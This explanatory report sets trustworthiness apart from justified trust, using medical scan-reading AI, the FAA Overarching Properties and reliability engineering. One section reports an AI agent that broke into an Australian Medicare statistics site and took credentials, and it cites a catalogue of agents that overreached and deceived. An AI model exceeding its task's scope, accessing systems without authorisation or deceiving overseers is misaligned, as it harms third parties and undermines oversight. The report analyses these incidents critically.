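# Trustworthiness as functioning as intended, and how it differs from justified trust

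## What trust, trustworthiness and justification mean

Trustworthiness is a property of a system. In the basic engineering sense, a system is trustworthy if it functions as intended under the conditions it will meet. Trust is an attitude that a person or organisation, the trustor, takes towards the system. Trust is justified if the trustor's evidence gives good reason for it. A system can be trustworthy even if nobody has good reason to trust it, as with a sound bridge that no engineer has ever inspected. Trust can also be justified when the system is not trustworthy, as when a bridge with a hidden crack passes a careful inspection.

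Engineers have mostly studied the property of trustworthiness and psychologists the attitude of trust, while philosophers have asked what makes trust reasonable. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the three groups together, because doctors, lenders and judges now use systems whose workings they cannot follow. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe trust and trustworthiness as "entirely disentangled", meaning that people can trust a model that does not deserve it or fail to trust one that does. Researchers still confuse the two. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite a paper that defines trustworthiness as the confidence that a model will act as intended, but this is a definition of trust.

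Confusing trust with trustworthiness matters in practice because many other things affect how far people trust a system. Peters and Visser list the user's expertise, personality and culture, the complexity of the task and the kind of technology. A company that sees its users' trust rise therefore learns little about whether its product works. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, find that policy and research differ in the same way. The European Union's ethics guidelines set conditions for the system to meet, whereas researchers who study users ask when and why people actually trust.

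Trustworthiness is also relative to a task. One person trusts another to do a particular thing, and may not trust them with anything else. Jacovi and colleagues apply this to machines using the idea of a contract, an explicit or implicit statement of what the system will do. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract, which includes the context of use. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) similarly defines trustworthiness as the capability to uphold predefined commitments that ensure correct functioning. Its examples of such commitments are predictive performance, fairness and technical reliability.

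An AI that reads medical scans might have a specification, a written record of what it should do, that requires it to flag at least 95% of tumours above a stated size in the patients and on the scanners of a particular hospital. If the AI achieves that, it is trustworthy in that respect. It may still miss smaller tumours, raise many false alarms or do badly at another hospital. The trustor is a radiologist who has to decide how much weight to give the AI's flags and how closely to look at the scans it doesn't flag.

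### Justified, well-grounded and warranted trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes two standards that the radiologist's trust can meet. Trust is justified if it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence. It is well-grounded if the trustee is in fact trustworthy. The entry adds that trust is sometimes justified even when the trustee is not trustworthy.

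This follows from how justification works for beliefs of any kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* cites physicists in the late 1700s, who had excellent reasons to believe Newton's theory but were wrong. Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) states the underlying principle that the quality of the believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. On this view, two radiologists can trust the same reader equally, but one's trust can be better justified because she has studied the trial reports and the other has seen only the brochure.

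Philosophers have offered reasons other than evidence to trust. A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the doctors simply because trusting them keeps her calm. The Stanford entry discusses this as a possible kind of rationality, but some philosophers deny that usefulness can be a reason for trust. A hospital may save money if its staff trust its scan-reading software, but the saving is not evidence that the software finds tumours. "Justified" below refers to evidence alone.

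"Warranted" has a less settled meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for trust that is justified, trust that is well-grounded, and trust that is merely possible in the circumstances. Jacovi and colleagues define it more narrowly, and this report uses only their definition from here on. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the trustworthiness would change the trust.

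Their illustration is a model with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, so the two often occur together, but the interface does not improve the predictions. Suppose the radiologist trusts the scan reader because its display looks professional. If an engineer secretly degraded the reader until it caught only half the tumours, her trust would not change. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the undegraded reader does flag 95% of tumours, in which case her trust is well-grounded and the reader will work as she expects. Calibrated trust, by contrast, is trust whose level matches the system's actual trustworthiness, whatever the cause of the match.

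### Four combinations

Whether the radiologist's evidence supports trust is a separate question from whether the reader meets its specification. Suppose the reader flagged about 97% of the relevant tumours in a sound trial on similar patients, and it flags 97% in her clinic. Her trust is then both justified and well-grounded.

Breast screening offers something close to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. In the interim analysis of 80,033 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later result of 6.4 against 5.0, with 44% less reading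 work for the radiologists and no significant rise in false positives. This is strong evidence, but the trial measured radiologists working with AI in a Swedish public programme, so it supports trust in that combination more than in the software alone.

Suppose that a reader is just as good but nobody has tested it. Trust in it would be well-grounded, but the radiologist has no good reason to trust it. It is sensible for her to withhold trust without distrusting the reader, since she has no reason to think it is bad either. Her patients would then miss out on a benefit. If the later MASAI figures carried over to a programme that screens 100,000 women, going without such a system would mean about 140 fewer cancers found. If she instead adopted the reader because of a sales pitch, her patients would do well, but only by luck.

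Many AI systems that read medical scans have little public evidence behind them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives the American total in its title, and 1,059 of those devices are for radiology. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites an evaluation that found public reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market by a route that requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that this route does not require prospective testing on people. Some of these devices presumably work very well, but clearance alone gives a radiologist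 little help in telling which ones do.

A bad reader can have a misleadingly good trial even if nobody cheated or was careless. For example, an honest trial at one hospital might find that the reader flagged 97% of the relevant tumours. The radiologist checks the trial's report and methods and finds nothing wrong. But her own hospital has older patients and different scanners, and the reader flags only 80% there. Her trust is justified, at least until she learns how much those differences matter, but it is not well-grounded. The reader will miss 200 of every 1,000 tumours above the stated size, while the specification allows 50. If she looks less closely at unflagged scans, some of the patients with missed tumours will be diagnosed late.

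*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review of six studies, finds that performance was lower on outside data than in internal validation in all six. Most of the drops were modest. In one study, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% across different hospitals. The largest drop came when researchers tested a system on older trauma patients. Its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per hundred unaffected patients. Its sensitivity, the share of affected patients it caught, hardly changed, so a buyer whose specification mentioned only sensitivity would have seen no breach.

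In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Early results were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which the number of cancers found rose by 19.5% after CAD was introduced, and the share of malignancies caught at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. The drawback was a modest increase in the share of women called back for further tests, from 6.5% to 7.7%. By 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, American radiologists were using CAD on 74% of mammograms.

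Later studies were much less favorable. An observational study of community clinics found that CAD made radiologists' readings less accurate overall. Another study, from 2011, found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity. Yet *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016 more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system. CAD cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

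A radiologist who adopted CAD because of the early results had good reason to expect that it would improve their reading, though that expectation was probably wrong. A colleague who still expected this in 2012, after the later studies had been published, had much less reason to, even if the software had not changed. The justification for trusting a tool can therefore change with the evidence while its trustworthiness stays the same. Whether CAD is trustworthy also depends on what it is trusted to do. In Freer and Ulissey's study, the software caught 40 of 49 lesions and the radiologist caught 41, but CAD did not deliver the promised improvement in radiologists' reading.

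A bad reader with no good evidence in its favor is a simpler case. A radiologist has reason not to trust it, and if she doesn't, she avoids the harm. If she trusts it anyway, because a colleague is enthusiastic or the price is low, her patients run the same risk as those of the radiologist with the misleading trial, but she, unlike that radiologist, could have known better.

Much of the literature describes these problems in other terms. Overtrust, as Haritz and colleagues use the term, is confidence in a system that does not deserve it, and it exposes people to preventable harm. Undertrust is the rejection of a safe and reliable system, and it deprives people of the benefits. Jacovi and colleagues call the results misuse and disuse. All these terms compare the trustor's attitude with the system and leave out the trustor's evidence. A radiologist who turns down a good but untested AI reader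 is undertrusting it, but she is being reasonable. She needs a trial of the reader, and training her to be more open to AI would be the wrong remedy. Likewise, a radiologist who trusted a bad reader on good evidence would gain little from a lecture on scepticism, but checking the reader on her own hospital's scans might have caught the problem.

### Reliance

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will happen, with no view of the motives or duties behind it. People rely on chairs and on the weather without needing to be certain of them. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something further, and their usual evidence is how people may fairly react when things go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that gives way under a vase. The owner may be disappointed, but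 it would be out of place to feel betrayed. Theories differ over whether the further ingredient is goodwill, a commitment or something else. On several of them an AI scan reader is not the right kind of thing to trust, since, as *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) notes, an AI has no goodwill towards its patients. Kelsall (2024) also rejects the majority view, arguing that trust does not require reliance at all. A woman who needs a cat sitter may trust two friends equally but rely only on the one who lives on her street. Paul Faulkner, more permissively, recognises a "predictive" kind of trust, which is reliance together with the belief that the trustee will do what is needed. A radiologist can have that attitude to a scan reader without supposing that the software owes her anything, and this is all that trust in a system means in the basic sense.

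## What it is for a system to work as intended

The phrase "as intended" can refer to a system's desired behaviour, its specification or its implementation, and these can differ. The desired behaviour is what stakeholders need from the system, including safety and compliance with the law. For the scan reader, this is roughly to help radiologists find the cancers that matter without alarming too many healthy patients. The specification is the written record of the desired behaviour, in this case a document requiring the system to flag at least 95% of tumours above a stated size. The implementation is the hardware or software that people build, in this case the program running on the hospital's computers.

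A hospital can write a requirement that does not match what its doctors need, and a programmer can build something that does not meet the requirement. These mistakes call for different remedies, because even a careful check of the program against the requirement can reveal only the second.

### How a system can meet its specification and still fail

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its service, which is its behaviour as users perceive it. A failure occurs when the service departs from what the function requires, either because the service does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the function.

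Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 tumours above the stated size, of which 900 are a common type and 100 are a rare, fast-growing type. The scan reader flags 891 of the common ones and 60 of the rare ones. That is 95.1% of the total, so the scan reader meets its specification. But it has missed 40 of the 100 tumours that the doctors most needed to catch early. This is a failure under the definition above, caused by a specification that set one target for all tumours together.

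Some engineers define failure more narrowly, as a departure from the written specification. This makes disputes easy to settle because both sides can consult the same document. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) reports that the aviation industry rejects this definition. If a part of an aircraft does not do what people intended, the industry counts that as a failure, even if the mistake was in how the intention was written down.

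Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures under the broader definition can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences. The hospital might learn of the missed tumours a year later, when an unusual number of patients come back with advanced cancer. The vendor could then point to the 95.1% and deny that anything had gone wrong. The broader definition still suits trustworthiness better, because the radiologist trusts the reader to help her find dangerous cancers, and it can fail to do that even when it meets its specification.

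A specification can be wrong because its writers left things out, misinterpreted what people told them, made unwarranted assumptions, contradicted themselves or mistyped. It can also include unjustifiably high requirements. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of AAS, the planned replacement for America's ageing air traffic control computers. Its specification at first allowed three seconds of complete outage per year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. The project failed and wasted $1.5 billion, though Avižienis and colleagues attribute that to an organisation that was not competent to do the job.

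### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, invited experts from industry and government to a workshop on how it approves software and electronics for aircraft. The working group that grew out of it wanted to boil a large body of detailed objectives down to a few general ones. By April 2019 it had settled on three "Overarching Properties". If a product has all three, the group holds, a regulator can properly approve it for use on an aircraft. In the terms used here, they are:

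- Intent: the specification captures the desired behaviour correctly and completely.
- Correctness: the implementation meets the specification under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: whatever in the implementation the specification does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Holloway, who explains the properties on the group's behalf, calls the specification the "defined intended behavior". The group avoided familiar words such as "requirements" because people tend to ignore a written definition of a word they think they know.

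A product lacks Correctness if it does not meet its specification, and it lacks Intent if its specification does not describe its function. The reader that missed 40 fast-growing tumours lacks Intent, provided that the doctors had made clear how much those tumours mattered. Its programmers did nothing wrong. A reader would lack Correctness if, for example, its specification was sound and covered the hospital's oldest scanner, but the program misread images from that scanner and flagged only 80% of the tumours on them.

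In the definition of Correctness, "foreseeable" covers all known conditions, including abnormal ones, so the scan reader also has to cope with a patient who moves during the scan. Holloway warns against dismissing every condition that seems very improbable, and against demanding that engineers plan for anything a person could imagine. The group left the line between these extremes to established practice and common sense, but noted that engineers have more often underestimated the range of conditions than overestimated it.

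Innocuity is the least familiar of the three. Forbidding a product from containing anything its specification does not require would be impractical, because engineers often reuse existing components, which may do more than the new product needs. Design decisions also create requirements that no stakeholder asked for, and somebody has to check that these are safe.

Suppose the vendor builds the scan reader on top of a general imaging package, which also has a feature that moves unflagged scans to the end of the radiologist's list. The hospital never asked for this feature, and the specification does not mention it. The reader flags 97% of tumours, so it has Correctness. Then the feature moves the scan of a patient with a collapsed lung and no tumour to the end of the list, and nobody looks at it until the next day. Tests of tumour detection would all have missed this problem, because the reader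 detects tumours well.

Innocuity would be redundant if specifications were complete. The desired behaviour, as Holloway defines it, already includes anything that the stakeholders want the product not to do, so a complete specification would forbid the reader to delay urgent scans, and the reader above would have violated it. In practice, nobody can write down every harmful thing that a product must not do. Making Innocuity a separate property means that the vendor has to examine whatever the package does beyond its specification and show that it is harmless, so the hospital does not have to think of the list-reordering feature in advance and prohibit it.

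A product can have any of the three properties without the others, but it needs all three for approval, except perhaps where it cannot affect safety at all. It is less certain that having all three is enough. The working group assumed that no product with all three would deserve rejection. Since 2016 its members have challenged doubters to describe a counterexample, and by 2019 nobody had. Holloway calls this suggestive but not proof.

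He also distinguishes what the properties mean from how anyone can know that a product has them. To illustrate this, he imagines a world with a perfect oracle named Quinn. If Quinn confirmed that a landing system had Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, a regulator could approve it without knowing anything about who built it or how. Real regulators have no oracle, so they must rely on evidence and argument, which assurance cases are meant to provide.

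### Whose intention counts

The three properties presuppose that there is one desired behaviour to record, but the people around a system often want different things. If 100 of 10,000 patients have tumours, the scan reader might flag 95 of the tumours and raise 300 false alarms at one setting, and flag 98 and raise 1,200 at a more sensitive one. Many patients would accept 900 more false alarms to find three more tumours, but a hospital manager who bought the reader to save radiologists' time might not. The vendor may prefer whichever setting looks better in a trial. Each of them could complain at one of the settings that the reader was not doing what it should.

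Holloway defines stakeholders as those who have both an interest in what the product does and the authority to influence its design. The vendor qualifies, and so does a hospital large enough to negotiate. A patient has the interest but usually not the authority. Her needs are included indirectly, because the desired behaviour must include whatever the safety assessment identifies and whatever regulations require. This protects her against dangers that safety engineers and regulators have thought of, but she has no say over the sensitivity setting. A specification that satisfies everyone with authority can still be unjust to her.

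A further difficulty is that users find new uses for a system. If a radiologist uses a scan-reading system on children when its specification covers only adults, bad results do not show that the system is untrustworthy for adults. But once the vendor learns that many radiologists do this, it becomes a known condition of use, and the vendor has some responsibility for addressing it.

There may be no general answer to whose intention should prevail, although philosophers who derive a thing's function from its history would look for an answer there. Engineers can, however, say whose specification they mean. Holloway allows for several specifications within one project, for instance when different companies build the parts of a complex system and each part has its own stakeholders. Naming the specification would also help a hospital. A tumour-detection system may flag 95% of the tumours in the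 vendor's reference collection, as the vendor's specification requires, but only 88% of those in the hospital's own patients, which falls short of the hospital's specification. It is then trustworthy with respect to the vendor's specification but not the hospital's, and a brochure that describes it as "trustworthy" without naming the specification is of little use to the radiologist.

Stakeholders may all agree and still not know what they need. The Overarching Properties assume that stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour, and an applicant only has to state this assumption, not justify it. People in aviation have long inferred competence from success in following the field's guidelines, and Holloway adds that the group could make the assumption a requirement if that practice stopped working.

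This assumption matters more than it may appear to, because the desired behaviour consists of the needs that stakeholders express. If no doctor ever mentioned that the rare tumours needed a separate target, and the safety assessment overlooked them too, then the specification still records everything that anyone asked for. The scan reader would have Intent, Correctness and, as far as anyone can tell, Innocuity, and it would still miss 40 of the 100 most dangerous tumours. Avižienis and colleagues would count that as a failure, since they compare the service with the function, not with what people said about it. A hospital buying its first AI scan reader has less reason to rely on the assumption than aircraft makers, who have had decades to learn what they need from a landing system.

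### Systems that learn from data

Traditional software starts from a written specification, and engineers can trace each part of the program back to a requirement. Developers of a learned system instead collect examples and choose a training objective, a formula that scores the system's outputs. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, its parameters, to improve the score. In a system that detects tumours, for example, scans that radiologists have labelled "tumour" or "no tumour" take the place of a written description of what a tumour looks like. The data set and the objective therefore become part of the specification.

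The data set and the objective can each record the wrong thing. If the radiologists who labelled the scans overlooked a certain kind of tumour, the data set in effect specifies that the reader should overlook it too. Suppose the objective rewards the share of correct answers, and 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour. A reader that never flags anything is right 9,900 times and scores 99%. Developers usually avoid this by counting a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm, but somebody then has to choose how much worse, and that choice settles the disagreement between the patients and the hospital manager, often without either of them knowing about it.

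Innocuity presents a different problem, because the parameters of a neural network can't be separated into those that serve a requirement and those that don't. An engineer can, at least in principle, go through an ordinary program and mark the parts that serve no requirement, but in a network the same parameters contribute to many outputs, both required and unrequired. The alternative is to examine what the network does, but there are too many possible inputs to check them all. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has more than 10^240 possible versions, and medical scans are far larger. Traditional software can have just as many possible inputs, but engineers can often read the code and see that it treats large groups of them alike.

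*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) lists several projects that applied the Overarching Properties to learned systems. One was a neural network that monitored the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The engineers could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because they could not establish that their data represented the conditions the battery would meet. They did establish Innocuity, even though nobody can list everything a network might do. This was probably because the monitor's only output is an estimate of the battery's health, so the engineers only had to consider what an unexpected estimate could lead to. A scan reader that only marks images is similar. Innocuity is much harder to establish for a learned system that can run commands or send messages.

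The same list includes a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It imitates a table of rules that engineers had already validated, so they could compare the network with a conventional specification. They combined mathematical verification with safety checks during flight. At the other extreme, developers working on a neural network for detecting peripherals had difficulty even specifying the range of conditions in which it was supposed to operate. Learned systems can therefore sometimes be checked against what was intended, depending largely on whether people could have written the specification without the data.

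### How practitioners define a trustworthy system

Daw and Holloway insist that the three properties express old principles in a new way, and that only a few details of their wording are specific to aviation. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues offer some support in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), for which they interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and insurance. They report that the interviewees converged on nearly the same definition: a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing it is not supposed to do.

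The definition matches the Overarching Properties closely but not exactly. Doing nothing else corresponds to Innocuity but is stricter, since Innocuity permits harmless extras. Doing the right thing consistently corresponds to Correctness. Intent is missing, or at least hidden in the word "supposed", because the definition does not require people to have recorded the right aim. One interviewee, a senior architect in telecommunications, did raise this problem and recommended having one AI system write a program and another write its tests: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should." If one system does both jobs and misreads what the customer wants, the tests will contain the same misreading and the program will pass them.

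The researchers interviewed only eighteen people, chosen for variety, so the findings can't be generalised to their professions. The three-part wording is also the researchers' own synthesis. The architects in defence and telecommunications expressed the part about doing nothing else most clearly. Others mentioned privacy, regulatory compliance, traceability or human oversight. One, who modernises companies' software, said "I don't trust AI at all" and attributed trustworthiness to the checks around a model instead of to the model. The interviews are better evidence that the three parts come naturally to experienced engineers than that they cover everything those engineers care about.

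Bosch and colleagues also found that this definition conflicts with generative AI, which can answer the same question differently each time. A development lead in airline crew planning described the difficulty as "8 out of 10 correct", meaning that most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong. The defence architect first asked for a predictable system that gives the same result when a person does the same thing twice. When the interviewer pressed him, he accepted that a model's wording could vary as long as the facts were right, and suggested defining success with a margin of error.

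This amounts to rewriting the specification to describe a range of acceptable outputs, which is reasonable. The scan reader's specification already does this by allowing the reader to miss 5% of tumours. A margin of error helps less with the defence architect's other worry, a system "talking to some secret server somewhere". It is hard to see what number of secret conversations would be tolerable, whereas people can agree on a tolerable number of missed tumours because the alternative is to miss more of them.

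### An agent that broke into a government website

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, did something much like what the defence architect feared. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked a model to find how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model could not find the figure, and it then broke into the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, took internal files and login credentials, and left its own files behind.

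OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that during internal training and evaluation its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, which Compton (2026) also reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*. The incident is good evidence about the model involved, an internal test version that evidently could reach live government websites. It is weak evidence about how OpenAI's public products behave, because the test version lacked their safety measures.

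The task called for a number but not for stolen credentials, and a report that the figure was unavailable would have been acceptable. The break-in was therefore extra behaviour with an unacceptable impact, so it failed Innocuity. This stretches the original definition a little. The working group had in mind parts of a product, such as leftover functions in a reused component, whereas the agent devised its course of action as it worked. The group was also concerned with impacts on aircraft safety, which a theft of credentials does not endanger. But for a system that acts on its own, unrequired behaviour is the natural counterpart of unrequired parts, and anyone adapting the properties to agents would have to decide afresh which impacts are unacceptable.

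Other classifications are possible. If OpenAI's written instructions to the model prohibited unauthorised access, the model also violated its specification and lacked Correctness. If they did not, the specification omitted a constraint that the law imposes on everyone, and Intent failed as well. In either case, it was a failure of Innocuity. People who ask about spending on skin medicines don't think to add that the model shouldn't use unauthorised access to find the answer.

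The agency that runs the Medicare service had an interest in what the model did but no authority over its design. On Holloway's definition it was not a stakeholder, so its interests could be represented only through the law and OpenAI's own safety assessment. The people left out of a scan reader's specification are at least patients of the hospital that uses it, whereas an agent with internet access can harm people who have never heard of it. OpenAI noticed the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing old training runs, and according to Stanciuc it informed the agency on 10 September.

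The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 similar cases, in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It grades each for "overreach", meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. In 25 of them the agent combined overreach with deception. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Twenty-one of the 44 cases come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and the catalogue includes only the most interesting cases from its own tests, so the total does not show how often agents overreach.

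## How reliability engineering measures working as intended

A system that works as intended today may fail tomorrow, so engineers also want to know how often and for how long it will work. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, defines reliability as the probability that a system will perform its intended function for a given period, without failure and under stated conditions.

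Somebody has to specify which function the probability refers to. The scan reader might return a result within a minute for 99.9% of scans but flag only 95% of tumours. A vendor could honestly advertise the first figure as the scan reader's reliability, and a radiologist could easily mistake it for the second.

The conditions include how people operate the system, the stress on it, its surroundings and its maintenance, according to the entry *reliability* in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). For the scan reader, they would include the patients, the scanners and the vendor's updates. The reader flagged 97% of tumours in an honest trial and 80% at the radiologist's own hospital, and both figures were correct because its reliability was different under each set of conditions.

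Electropedia also allows the period to be given in operating cycles or distance travelled instead of hours, provided that the unit is clear. For a system that people use from time to time, the natural unit is a single use, and engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen use. If a "use" means a scan that shows a relevant tumour, a reader that misses 5% of them has a pfd of 0.05. If it means any scan, the same reader has a pfd of 0.0005, assuming that one patient in 100 has such a tumour and that false alarms don't count as failures.

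### Failure rates and repeated uses

The simplest formula applies to a system with a constant failure rate, which means that a new machine and a year-old one that still works are equally likely to fail in the next hour. If the rate is λ, the probability of working without failure for a time t is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. For a rate of 0.0001 failures per hour and a period of 1,000 hours, λt is 0.1 and R is about 0.905. Multiplication gives the same answer: the machine has a 0.9999 chance of getting through each hour, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is also about 0.905. A hospital with 100 such machines should expect nine or ten of them to fail within 1,000 hours.

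The mean time to failure is 1/λ, in this case 10,000 hours. Only 37% of machines last that long, so a buyer who takes the mean for a typical lifetime would overestimate it. Half have failed by about 6,900 hours, according to the median formula in NIST's *Exponential*, a page from the American standards agency's engineering handbook.

Many products fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when they wear out. NIST recommends the formula for the long period in between. Software doesn't wear out, and a program that mishandles a certain kind of image may do so every time. Its failures look random only because nobody can predict when such an image will arrive. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces many of them, the failure rate can jump even though the program hasn't changed.

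For a task with several steps, the corresponding formula is pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that such an agent's chance falls below one half at the 69th step. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, which means making a tenth as many errors.

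### When errors are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the chance of success at another. Errors are often not independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step. Over 100 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones without an error, or 57% overall, compared with the 37% that the formula gives. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the simple product understates reliability when successes at different steps are positively correlated.

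For backups, the same kind of correlation makes the simple product underestimate the chance of failure. If two scan readers each miss 5% of tumours and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25%. But two copies of the same program will miss the same tumours, so the second copy adds nothing and the hospital still misses 5%. Avižienis and colleagues call failures that result from similar errors common-mode failures. The usual remedy is to have separate teams design the original and the backup, but this does not guarantee independence, because unrelated mistakes sometimes have similar effects. For instance, two vendors might both have trained their readers on data with too few rare tumours.

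### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Reliability is one of several attributes that engineers group under the term dependability. Avižienis and colleagues list five:

- Availability is readiness for correct service. The scan reader is running when a scan arrives.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service. The reader keeps working through the day's scans.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
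- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations. Nobody has tampered with the program or the stored scans.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

One system can be more available than another but less reliable. A reader that crashes for one minute every day is available 99.93% of the time, but it never gets through a week without failing. A reader that runs all year except for one two-week breakdown is available only 96% of the time, but it is much more reliable over a typical week.

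A system can also be reliable but unsafe. Suppose an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, is specified to deliver whatever dose the nurse enters, with no upper limit, and has done so a million times without a mistake. If a tired nurse then types 100 instead of 10, the pump delivers ten times the right dose. It has met its specification and may have killed the patient. *CSCI 441*, a set of software engineering course notes from Fort Hays State University, distinguishes reliability, which concerns whether a system conforms to its specification, from safety, which concerns whether it can cause damage, even when it does conform. Even if the overdose counts as a failure because the specification was inadequate, one such overdose in a million deliveries would still leave the pump 99.9999% reliable.

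A lift that breaks down twice a week is unreliable, but it is still safe if its brakes hold every time and the passengers can call for help. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Stopping is a safe failure for a lift, but not for an aircraft engine in flight. Whether stopping is safe for a scan reader depends on the hospital. Little harm follows if the radiologists go back to reading every scan themselves, but patients could suffer if the scans pile up unread.

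The safety engineer Nancy Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a reliability specialist with more than 30 years in the field, quotes her and accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe, but maintains that reliability and safety are correlated. Both views can be right. Reliable systems may be safer on average, but a buyer can't infer that a pump is safe from its reliability figure.

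### Two definitions of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted", and the alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell explain in *Dependability and its Threats* that they added the second because systems usually fail at some point, so people need a criterion for deciding whether a system that has failed is still dependable.

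The original definition makes justification part of dependability. Suppose two scan readers are identical but nobody knows it, and one has passed a sound trial while the other has never had one. A radiologist can justifiably trust the first. Whether she can justifiably trust the second depends on what "can" means. If it means that she already has the evidence, the second reader is not dependable, and passing a trial would make it dependable without any change to its code. If it means that she would find good evidence if she looked, both readers are dependable, but mentioning justification adds little to the definition.

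On the alternative definition, both readers are dependable if their failures are rare and mild enough, and a trial only helps people find out whether they are. This is closer to the basic sense of trustworthiness because it separates what the system does from what anyone knows about it. People still have to decide which failures are acceptable, and Avižienis and colleagues use a dependability specification for this, which sets how frequent and severe failures may be in a given environment. The same reader could therefore be dependable as a third check on every scan but undependable as the only check.

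The field has not settled on either approach. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell list trustworthiness as a neighbouring concept and define it as "assurance that a system will perform as expected", which again makes it partly a matter of evidence. But a Reliabilityweb article on the IEC's dependability committee quotes a definition of dependability as the ability to perform "as and when required", which mentions neither trust nor justification.

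### Building a dependable system and gaining confidence in it

Avižienis and colleagues describe three stages of a failure. A fault is the cause, such as a mistake in a program. An error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the error affects the service that users receive. Suppose a programmer assumes that every scanner records sizes in millimetres. The fault stays dormant until the hospital connects a scanner that uses centimetres. The program then stores a 12-millimetre tumour as 1.2 millimetres, which is an error, and the reader fails to flag the tumour because it seems too small.

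Engineers deal with faults in four ways. Fault prevention keeps mistakes out of the program, for example by requiring every measurement to carry its unit. Fault tolerance keeps an error from becoming a failure. For example, a program might detect that a patient's chest appears to be three centimetres wide and send the scan to a radiologist. Fault removal finds mistakes by testing or inspecting the code, and corrects them. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause.

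According to Avižienis and colleagues, preventing and tolerating faults provides the ability to deliver a service that people can trust, and removing and forecasting faults provides confidence in that ability. This division is close to the one between trustworthiness and justified trust. A programmer who adds the check on chest width improves the reader even if no radiologist knows about it. A statistician who estimates how often the reader fails does not change it, but gives the radiologists better grounds for trusting or distrusting it.

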